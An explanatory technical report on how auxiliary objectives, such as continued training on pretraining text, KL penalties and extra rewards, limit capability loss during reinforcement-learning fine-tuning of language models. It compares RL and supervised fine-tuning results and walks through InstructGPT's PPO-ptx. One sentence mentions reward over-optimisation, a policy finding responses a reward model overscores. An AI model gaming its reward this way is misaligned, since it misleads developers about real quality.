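# Auxiliary objectives that preserve general capability during reward-based fine-tuning: how they are built, balanced and evaluated

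## What are reward-based fine-tuning, capability loss and auxiliary objectives?

Reward-based fine-tuning is the further training of a language model by reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring system rates them, and training raises the probability of responses that score well. Developers use it to make models more helpful in conversation and better at work such as mathematics and programming. But the score covers only part of what a model can do, and abilities it doesn't measure can get worse while the score goes up. Researchers call this capability loss, or forgetting. An auxiliary objective is a second training signal that developers add to the same run to prevent it. For example, they might mix some training on ordinary text with the rewarded maths problems.

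### From pretraining to RL

In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes a very large body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) at each position. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The model gains most of its broad knowledge at this stage, but it is not yet an assistant. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a pretrained model given the question "What is the capital of France?" continues with the same question about Germany and Italy.

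Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with that. Developers collect prompts together with good responses and train the model, still by next-token prediction, to reproduce the responses. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

a loss (a number that training pushes down) that shrinks as the model finds the example responses more probable. The model seen in this way, as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, is called the policy.

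In the RL stage, the policy produces its own responses instead of copying examples, and each response receives a reward $r(x, y)$. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and its score serves as the reward. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward by checking the response, for instance by comparing its final answer with the known one or by running its code.

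*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for RLHF with InstructGPT, OpenAI's fine-tuned version of GPT-3. InstructGPT's training used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for RL. Recipes have since grown. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, an openly documented model, was trained on roughly a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs before a small RLVR stage on about 10,000 prompts. By 2026, some developers were training ten or more specialist copies of a model with SFT and RL, then training a single model to imitate them. Even so, the prompts in any one RL run cover only a small fraction of what the model learned in pretraining.

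### The basic objective

RL in its textbook form starts from a random policy that has nothing to lose. A language model enters RL with a great many abilities already in place, so developers usually hold it near its starting point. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before RL, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

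The first term is the average reward over prompts from the training set $\mathcal{D}$. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to where it began, which limits how much it can change to increase the reward.

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$:

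$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two are identical. It is also asymmetric: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P)$ generally differ, which matters for preserving abilities. Suppose the reference model solves a certain problem by algebra half the time and with a diagram the other half, and both methods work. After some RL, the policy uses algebra 99% of the time. Then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is about 0.64 and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$ is about 1.61. If the diagram method vanishes completely, the first number rises only to 0.69, while the second becomes infinite. The standard penalty is the first kind, usually called reverse KL. It heavily penalizes a policy for producing things the reference model would almost never produce, but penalizes it fairly lightly for dropping something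 the reference model used to do. The second kind, forward KL, penalizes such omissions heavily.

The objective has a known solution. If training could reach the optimum exactly, Lambert shows, the policy would be

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\propto$ means "proportional to": the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards reward. Two responses with equal reward would keep their original odds relative to each other, so in principle algebra and diagrams would both survive. Real runs stop well short of the optimum, though, and many recent recipes for reasoning models set $\beta$ to zero.

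Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to reduce over-optimisation of the reward model, in which the policy finds responses that the reward model scores too highly. People have since hoped that the penalty would also protect unrelated abilities.

### PPO and GRPO

Two algorithms recur throughout this research. Both have the policy generate responses and compute an *advantage* for each one, which is how much better its reward was than expected. They then raise the probability of the tokens in responses with positive advantage and lower it for the rest. The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

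Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward for a partly written response. The advantage is, roughly, the actual reward minus that prediction. PPO also limits the size of each step, because otherwise a few lucky responses could change the policy a lot. It tracks the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the slightly older policy that wrote the batch. Once that ratio has moved past a set margin in the favoured direction, perhaps 20%, the token stops contributing to the update.

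The value model is typically about as large as the policy, which makes PPO expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to do without it. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, and the group itself supplies the expectation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose a model attempts one maths problem eight times and receives a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. If two answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage rises to about +2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the rewards for that prompt. The DeepSeekMath run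 used groups of 64 responses. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on step size but puts the KL penalty directly in the loss, whereas PPO implementations usually subtract it from the reward at each token.

### Why a reward can erode what it does not measure

A language model has no separate compartment for French or for geometry. All its abilities draw on the same parameters, and an update that raises the probability of good maths solutions changes the numbers that also produce translations. To a first approximation the effect on another ability depends on how the two gradients line up. If $g$ is the update direction from the rewarded task and $y'$ is a good response to some unrelated prompt $x'$, a small step of size $\eta$ changes its log-probability by

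$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, g \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x').$$

The maths training also helps with $x'$ if the product is positive, and does harm if it is negative. Both terms of the objective $J(\theta)$ average over prompts from $\mathcal{D}$. If $x'$ is not in $\mathcal{D}$, the objective does not include the policy's behaviour on it, so nothing in the training corrects that behaviour when it gets worse. Small harms can add up over thousands of steps while the reward curve looks excellent.

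The KL penalty also uses only prompts from the current task, so Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* that it cannot guarantee that a model keeps its broader knowledge. They add that reasoning pipelines often weaken or remove the penalty to encourage exploration, which may make forgetting worse.

A model can also lose capability on the rewarded prompts themselves. RL reinforces solutions that already score well, so the policy can become more reliable on its first attempt while its solutions become less varied. When it gets many attempts at a hard problem, it can then succeed less often than before. Phan and colleagues list this among the recurring failures of RLVR. The loss does not show up in a reward based only on the final answer.

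Shared parameters can also carry improvements from one task to another, so capability loss is not inevitable. *DeepSeekMath* reports that after RL on questions from two English-language maths collections, its 7-billion-parameter model improved on every benchmark evaluated, including two in Chinese (one rose from 84.6% to 88.8%). The gains did transfer, but all the benchmarks tested mathematics, so the result is little evidence about other tasks, such as summarising a contract. Lambert makes the broader claim that RL tends to leave general capabilities intact, citing Tülu 3's RL stage as the example.

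*RL's Razor* (2025) offers a partial explanation. In its experiments, forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the trained and original policies, measured on the new task, and RL tended to find solutions with a smaller divergence than SFT did. It is still unclear why a larger shift on one task should damage others, and the paper leaves open whether interference between internal representations, limited capacity or something else is responsible. RL may therefore do less damage than SFT by default, but developers have no general way to tell in advance which abilities a particular reward will damage.

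### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is the capability loss that comes from training a model to behave as people want. The worry is that if well-behaved models are weaker, people have a reason to use less well-behaved ones.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) were among the first to measure such a tax in language models, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, and they did so without RL. They compared performance on each task with and without a long prompt before it, made up of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They also trained a model to make the same predictions without the prompt as it had made with it, a method they called context distillation.

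On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made small models clearly worse but improved models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, it slightly lowered scores at every size. The paper discusses the programming results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". The researchers warned that heavier interventions might well reduce performance more.

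Ouyang and colleagues found that the RL stage of InstructGPT's RLHF training lowered performance on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They called this an alignment tax. Some later writers use the term for any damage from fine-tuning, but this report uses it only for capability lost through alignment training. If a model gets worse at reading images after RL on maths problems, that is a capability loss but not an alignment tax.

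### The general form and its three families

If the trouble is that the objective contains nothing about the other abilities, the obvious remedy is to put something in. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ be the RL loss, which is the objective above with its sign reversed. With auxiliary objectives the run minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \sum_{k} \lambda_k\, \mathcal{L}_k(\theta).$$

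Each $\mathcal{L}_k$ is an auxiliary loss and each $\lambda_k$ is its loss weight. The gradients are summed with the same weights, so every update is a compromise between the objectives. An auxiliary loss protects nothing if its weight is too small, and the main reward stops improving if the weight is too large. Each auxiliary loss can also use its own data, which lets it respond to a decline on material outside the main task. The ordinary KL penalty cannot do this, even though it has the same mathematical form.

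Auxiliary losses were used in RL before RL was applied to language models. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) gave game-playing agents side tasks, such as changing the pixels on the screen, to speed up learning rather than to preserve old skills. The agents learned about ten times faster on a set of 3D maze games.

For language models the auxiliary losses fall into three families, according to what they use as a standard. The oldest is a loss on text. The run keeps doing some next-token prediction on pretraining documents or another curated collection, with the loss

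$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{text}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big],$$

as in the variant of PPO with which InstructGPT's developers reduced their alignment tax. It needs no reward and no labels. On the other hand it rewards good prediction of documents, which is only indirectly the ability to answer a user's question.

Another family of objectives uses the original model's outputs as the standard. A frozen copy of the model supplies responses or probabilities on a chosen set of prompts, and the loss grows as the policy departs from them. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a recent example, correctness-conditioned KL regularisation. Before training, the frozen copy answers each prompt in a separate set several times, and an automatic check keeps the correct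 answers. During training, a weighted forward-KL term in the GRPO loss keeps the relative probabilities among these correct answers near their original values, while allowing the policy to stop producing wrong ones. This addresses a standing objection to the family, that matching the old model preserves its mistakes along with its skills.

The same idea works outside RL. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), a frozen copy of the model from before the update generates practice examples for a list of older tasks, and the developers mix these into supervised training on the new task. In experiments on models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, this could also protect some abilities not on the list.

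The remaining family gives the other abilities their own rewards. A run on maths problems might also include questions about images, each with its own automatic check, so that a decline in either subject lowers the reward. Phan and colleagues do this for models that handle both text and images, and combine all the losses in a weighted sum. Because the rewards measure correctness, the protected ability can become better than it was in the original model, which exact imitation of that model would rule out. This approach needs prompts and a trustworthy score for each ability. Phan and colleagues note that these are hard to provide for translation, summarisation and image captioning, and their own runs use ordinary supervised examples for part of the general material.

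## How much ability does reward-based training lose when nothing protects it?

An auxiliary objective can only preserve ability that the run would otherwise lose. If plain RL lowers a model's score on its old benchmarks by half a point, a perfect auxiliary objective gains back only that half point, which has to be weighed against the extra compute and any loss in main reward. Since 2025 several groups have measured how much plain RL loses, usually when comparing it with SFT, and in most of their runs it lost very little. It does lose ability in some conditions, though, and average scores can hide that.

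### RL against supervised fine-tuning

*RL's Razor* reports one of the cleanest tests with no protection. It trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small assistant model, on maths problems, chemistry questions and tool use (picking the right software call for a request). The RL runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. The SFT runs used the same prompts with example responses, from DeepSeek R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry. Six benchmarks tested the model's older abilities: HellaSwag and WinoGrande for common sense, TruthfulQA for resisting common misconceptions, MMLU for exam knowledge, IFEval for following instructions and HumanEval for programming.

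Either method retains everything if it barely trains the model, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared Pareto fronts, meaning the best retention each method achieved at each level of new-task accuracy. As new-task accuracy rose, the old scores stayed nearly flat with RL but fell with SFT, most steeply for maths. RL also did better with OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model that was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers. That experiment used REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm than GRPO.

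Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same gap in four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic on given numbers. Then they tested it on the other two tasks, on competition maths and on two safety benchmarks. A larger Llama model wrote the SFT responses. For the two bigger models the results in percentage points were:

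| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT average drop elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO average drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

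A negative drop means the score improved. Five of the six GRPO runs ended within half a point of their starting scores. The sixth lost 3.4 points, about an eighth of what SFT lost. That figure is an average over five tests, so the score on one test could have fallen by 17 points while the other four did not change.

These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.05$. Chen and colleagues repeated them without the penalty and got a similar balance of gain and loss, except in the Llama models trained on IFEval.

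Both experiments started from models that already worked as assistants, whereas *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained. It ran GRPO for 140 steps on 47,000 maths problems with no KL penalty. The model's average on four maths benchmarks rose from 27.7 to 53.8. On four benchmarks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage, GRPO raised the average from 45.7 to 53.2, while SFT on the same maths problems with long worked solutions lowered it to 21.1. GRPO also improved programming, from 29.7 to 40.6.

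So maths training can transfer to general abilities, but some of this gain is probably the model learning to answer questions at all. The base model scored only 10% on conversational question answering, so it had little to forget. Huan and colleagues also audited more than 20 published reasoning models. All nine SFT models in their main comparison had become worse at the non-reasoning tasks. Most of the RL models had improved, but DAPO-Qwen-32B had become somewhat worse.

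### Does distance from the original model predict forgetting?

*RL's Razor* treats it as a law that the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, measured only on the *new* task, predicts how much the model forgets on everything else. If this held in general, developers could watch for forgetting without testing any old ability.

Most of the support comes from a toy problem called ParityMNIST. A small network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The researchers pretrained the network on this task and on recognising clothes, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. A quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both RL and SFT ($R^2 = 0.96$), while measures of how far the network's weights had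 moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL fit explained 71%. The paper attributes the remaining variation to noise in estimating KL and accuracy, which is plausible but untested.

The researchers also tested this idea directly on the toy problem. Suppose that for a picture of a 4 the original network gives probability 0.40 to "4", 0.15 to "8", 0.05 to "0" and 0.40 to odd digits. The always-correct policy closest to the original drops the odd digits and rescales the rest to about 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08. The researchers computed this "oracle" distribution for every image, drew labels from it and ran ordinary SFT on them. The network forgot less than it did under RL, while SFT on labels that sent every even digit to "0" made it forget much more. In this setting, the problem was the choice of target rather than SFT itself.

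RL tends towards the close target without anyone computing it. If $S$ is the set of correct responses, the nearest policy that is always correct is the original one restricted to $S$, and its distance is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid S)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = -\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(S).$$

*RL's Razor* proves that policy-gradient training with a 0-or-1 reward converges to the nearest correct policy, under conditions that real neural networks only roughly meet. By the formula, a model that already solves half of its problems needs to move by only 0.69, while one that solves 1% must move by at least 4.6. If the law is right, RL on tasks the model can hardly do should cause more forgetting, even when it finds the nearest correct policy.

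Later evidence for the law is mixed. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across their models, methods and tasks. When they used SFT to train Qwen 2.5 1.5B on its own earlier correct answers to MMLU, the divergence was 3.0 and the drop was 14.0 points. Training it on another model's answers produced a larger divergence, 9.2, but a smaller drop, 11.9. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of drift and found two models that had drifted equally far but kept 83% and 95% of their earlier performance. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) returned to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and science questions. RL again preserved more than SFT, including more of the model's internal circuits, but output KL alone did not fully predict the forgetting. A large divergence is therefore a reasonable warning sign,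 but a small one is not good enough evidence that old abilities are safe.

### The dispute over why RL forgets less

Unlike SFT, RL trains on responses from the current model (on-policy data), pushes down wrong answers as well as raising right ones, and often has a KL penalty. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attributes RL's reduced forgetting to the way it weights its updates. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt whose responses all earn the same reward, while SFT pushes the model towards the given answer even if it already produces that answer or cannot learn it. On this account, RL makes fewer unnecessary changes that might damage other abilities. The paper describes this explanation as empirically motivated, not proven.

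*RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* both argue that on-policy data is what limits forgetting. *RL's Razor* compared four training methods on the chemistry task. One was a simplified REINFORCE that trains only on the model's own correct answers, and it retained about as much as GRPO. Another, SimPO, learns from wrong answers but trains on a fixed dataset, and it forgot about as much as SFT. These results are good evidence against the view, which *RL's Razor* attributes to Lai and colleagues, that negative examples explain the difference in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* likewise found that REINFORCE without GRPO's advantage calculation forgot little, although the Llama model trained on IFEval lost 7.7 points with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO.

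Neither test does much harm to the idea of selective updates, because REINFORCE has a version of them too. With rewards of 0 and 1, it makes no update on a prompt that the model always fails. On a prompt that it always solves, the updates average out to nothing, since

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

This holds only if the responses come from the current policy. To that extent the two camps may be describing the same thing.

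The best practical evidence for on-policy data comes from SFT runs by Chen and colleagues. SFT on correct answers written by the original model still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of every epoch (one pass through the data), SFT reached similar accuracy with little or no forgetting. The severe forgetting in the first case is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the KL account, because the original model's correct answers are samples from the nearest correct policy, the same kind of target that worked so well in the toy problem. Training on them did not keep the language models close to the original. In Llama 3.2 1B trained on MMLU, the divergence reached 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO.

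Chen and colleagues used a simulation to explain why RL forgets less than SFT, although their objectives might suggest the opposite. SFT minimises forward KL to its target, which heavily penalises omissions, whereas RL minimises reverse KL. The simulation represented old knowledge and the new task as simple bell curves. A policy with a single peak forgot slightly less under forward KL. A policy with two peaks could move one of them to the new task under reverse KL and leave the other alone, while forward KL took probability away from the old peak. When they moved the new task further away, the policy began to forget under reverse KL as well.

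The simulation is useful as intuition, but it assumes that the target for RL includes the old behaviour and the SFT data do not. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states this assumption explicitly in a similar model. In that model, once replay puts a fraction $\lambda$ of old examples into the SFT data, the best solution gives exactly that fraction of its probability to the old behaviour. In a real RL run on maths problems, there is no guarantee that the target includes the model's existing translation ability.

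### How much of the gap is just learning rate?

The learning rate sets the size of each update, and these comparisons often used a much higher rate for SFT than for RL. Lai and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for RL. Huan and colleagues used $5\times10^{-5}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for RL, a fifty-fold difference.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) revisited the case where Chen and colleagues had seen SFT forget most, Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO's gain and showed essentially no forgetting. Chen and colleagues had also tried lower learning rates, but reported that SFT then failed to learn the task well enough. Smaller batches probably help because they allow more of these small updates in the same number of epochs. In another experiment by Joshi and colleagues, on tool use, the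 settings that scored 1.03 points lower on the new task kept 9.27 more points of older ability, so choosing settings by the new task alone would have selected the run that forgot more.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated the effect of the data source more strictly. They trained small models to imitate larger ones, using responses from either the small or the large model and keeping everything else fixed. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At $5\times10^{-5}$, they fell by 11 to 14 points, and it made little difference which model wrote the responses. Because the experiment used imitation rather than RL, it cannot show that RL would behave the same way, but it makes it hard to argue that on-policy data alone protects a model.

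This objection applies less to *RL's Razor*, which varied the learning rate for both methods over overlapping ranges, though its language-model runs used no rate below $10^{-5}$. Forgetting probably also depends on how similar the examples are to the model's own outputs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on solutions by a larger Qwen, and the Gemma model forgot across a much broader range of tasks. The Qwen model trained on these solutions beat the RL-trained models on a difficult science test.

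This weakens the claim that SFT must forget. It doesn't change the measurements of how much RL forgets, which an auxiliary objective has to improve on. But if RL forgets so little in large part because its steps are small, developers who raise its learning rate or train for much longer may not get the same result.

### Where RL does lose ability

Removing the KL penalty can matter even when the average score barely changes. Lai and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on seven visual tasks one after another. The model ended with an average of 60.0 on the seven tasks with the penalty and 59.5 without it. But without the penalty, the later stages were unstable, and the researchers had to restart from earlier checkpoints several times. They also tested the model on POPE, which measures whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture. When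 the model reasoned before answering, its score fell from 86.6 to 74.2 after training without the penalty, but rose to 88.5 after training with it. When the model trained without the penalty answered directly, it scored 87.6, up from 82.2 before training. So the model still had the ability, but training had damaged its use of it while reasoning.

In the same experiments, the loss of ability depended on the RL algorithm, so claims about forgetting in RL should name the algorithm. Training with ReMax, which compares each response with the model's single most likely one, lowered scores on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro by 12.1 points with reasoning but did not lower them without reasoning. It also lowered the score on a geometry task included in its training from 37.7 to 16.8. Training with GRPO caused no loss on either test.

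Narrow rewards are riskier than broad ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) trained models by RLVR on individual basic skills and compared each skill before and after. Llama and Gemma models improved a lot where they had been weak, but often got worse at skills they had already mastered. Qwen models mostly avoided large drops. *ReSI-Math* (2026) tested an extreme case, training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single problem at a time. Retraining it on an earlier problem raised success on that problem from 11 out of 16 to 16, but success on a family of related problems it had just mastered fell from 64 out of 64 to 23. The average on the full test fell only slightly, from 80.16 to 78.47.

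Small size alone does not seem to make a model lose much ability. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost at most 1.6 points on average after GRPO, and the 1.5-billion Qwen model lost at most 0.9. The 8-billion Llama model had the worst result, and model family seems to matter more than the number of parameters. None of these studies ran controlled RL on a model near frontier size. Most of the evidence also comes from rewards that a program can check, whereas InstructGPT's regressions came from training on a learned preference score.

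Long training can also reduce ability within the rewarded subject. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) describes progress in RLVR as a combination of gains and losses, in which the model learns to solve some problems and loses others it used to solve. Reported accuracy gives only the net result, so if a model gains 12 problems out of 100 and loses 7, the benchmark shows only a gain of 5. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that models learning hard problems gradually forgot easy ones. With 128 attempts per problem, prolonged training lowered the share of problems solved at least once, mainly because of losses on problems the original model could already solve. When models were trained only on hard problems, their success rate on previously unsolvable ones rose steadily.

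Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, can fall sharply when average accuracy barely changes. If RL reduces a model's success rate on a problem from 5% to 0.1%, its average accuracy on that problem drops by less than five points, but its chance of at least one success in 128 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 12%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) traces such declines to continued training on problems the model can already solve. In its experiments, restricting updates to the problems with the lowest initial success rates improved performance with 256 attempts. Training on the full set reduced it on the harder benchmarks, even though the model also learned to solve some problems it previously couldn't.

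## How does training on ordinary text alongside the reward protect abilities?

InstructGPT established this remedy. To reduce its alignment tax, Ouyang and colleagues kept training the model to predict pretraining text while it learned from the reward, and called the combination PPO-ptx. The models date from 2022 and are long obsolete, but the paper describes the settings, the failed alternatives and the side effects in unusual detail.

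### One update of PPO-ptx

The run maximises

$$J_{\text{ptx}}(\theta) = J(\theta) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{text}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

The first term, $J(\theta)$, is the basic objective given earlier, the average reward minus a KL penalty. The reference model here is the supervised model that RL started from. The second is the negated text loss, weighted by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0$, this is ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, which the paper calls "PPO".

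The policy first writes responses to a batch of 512 prompts. A reward model scores each response, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty at each token, with $\beta = 0.02$. The code then splits the batch into eight minibatches of 64 responses. For each minibatch, it computes the PPO gradient on the responses and the gradient of next-token prediction on 512 examples drawn at random from GPT-3's training data, eight for every response. It multiplies the second gradient by 27.8, adds it to the first, and updates the parameters once using the sum.

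The whole run used 256,000 responses, which works out to about 4,000 such steps and about two million pretraining examples. The responses came from only 31,000 different prompts, so the model answered each prompt about eight times. The pretraining text was far more varied than the rewarded task.

Rewards and log-probabilities are in different units, and the weight of 27.8 partly serves to convert one into the other, so it doesn't mean that the text had nearly 28 times as much influence as the reward. If someone rescaled the reward model so that every score was ten times larger, and scaled $\beta$ to match, $\gamma$ would have to become 278 to keep the same balance. The optimiser, Adam, also cancels most of the overall size of the gradient, so the weight mainly affects the direction of each step. There is no reason to expect 27.8 to be the right weight for a different reward and a different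 RL algorithm.

### Why predicting documents holds abilities in place

If $p$ is the distribution that the documents come from, the text loss splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big] = \text{entropy}(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The entropy of the text doesn't depend on the model, so lowering the loss means lowering the forward KL divergence, from the text to the model, which heavily penalises omissions. A model that lost its ability in French would do badly on every French document in the sample, even if it had improved elsewhere.

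The correction also gets stronger as the damage gets worse. Suppose the original model gives probability 0.9 to the word that really comes next in some document. The text gradient pushes up that word's score in proportion to $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. If RL has brought the probability down to 0.5, the push is five times as strong. More generally, near the parameters $\theta_0$ at which the text loss is lowest,

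$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\theta) \approx C\,(\theta - \theta_0),$$

where the matrix $C$ holds the second derivatives of the loss, its curvature. At $\theta_0$ the text gradient is zero, and the reward alone decides where the parameters go. As they move away, resistance builds up in the directions that matter for predicting text and stays weak in the others. So RL can still change the model a great deal, as long as the changes hardly affect its predictions of ordinary documents.

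InstructGPT's RL started from a model that SFT had already moved away from $\theta_0$. (The developers had mixed 10% pretraining data into SFT too.) The text loss therefore pulled the model back towards GPT-3 from the first step, and could repair damage from SFT as well as prevent new damage.

The argument that training on ordinary text protects abilities applies only to abilities the text exercises. A web corpus contains translations, arguments, code and exam questions, so predicting it exercises some of the abilities users want. But few web pages consist of an instruction followed by a short correct answer, and a model can predict documents well while responding badly to instructions.

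### What came back and what did not

The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuADv2 contains questions about paragraphs, including some that the paragraphs don't answer. DROP questions require counting or comparing figures in a passage. Both scores measure word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. BLEU, the translation score, measures overlap with a reference translation. The few-shot prompts contain solved examples, unlike the zero-shot prompts.

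| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 |

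These declines are large compared with those in the RL runs that researchers have measured since 2025. Plain PPO lowered the model's score by 18 points on few-shot SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. With solved examples in the prompt, adding the text loss reversed all of the decline on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of the declines on DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, PPO-ptx scored higher than GPT-3. HellaSwag checks to which of several endings the model assigns the highest probability, so it is the test in the table closest to what the text loss trains.

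On zero-shot DROP, PPO-ptx regained only about 2 of the 14 points that separated PPO from GPT-3. The SFT model had already fallen to 15.79, so supervised fine-tuning probably caused most of the drop and RL added little. This comparison is approximate because the SFT model in the table was trained for 16 epochs, while RL started from a model trained for two.

The smaller models did worse still without examples. On zero-shot SQuADv2, the 6-billion-parameter model scored 58.66 as GPT-3, 47.42 after PPO and 47.23 after PPO-ptx, so adding the text loss did not recover the drop. On zero-shot DROP, the same model scored 12.34 with PPO and 10.64 with PPO-ptx. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the text loss changed both scores by less than a tenth of a point. But when the 6-billion-parameter model was given solved examples, the text loss raised its SQuADv2 score from 52.34 to 63.78, above GPT-3's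 62.33.

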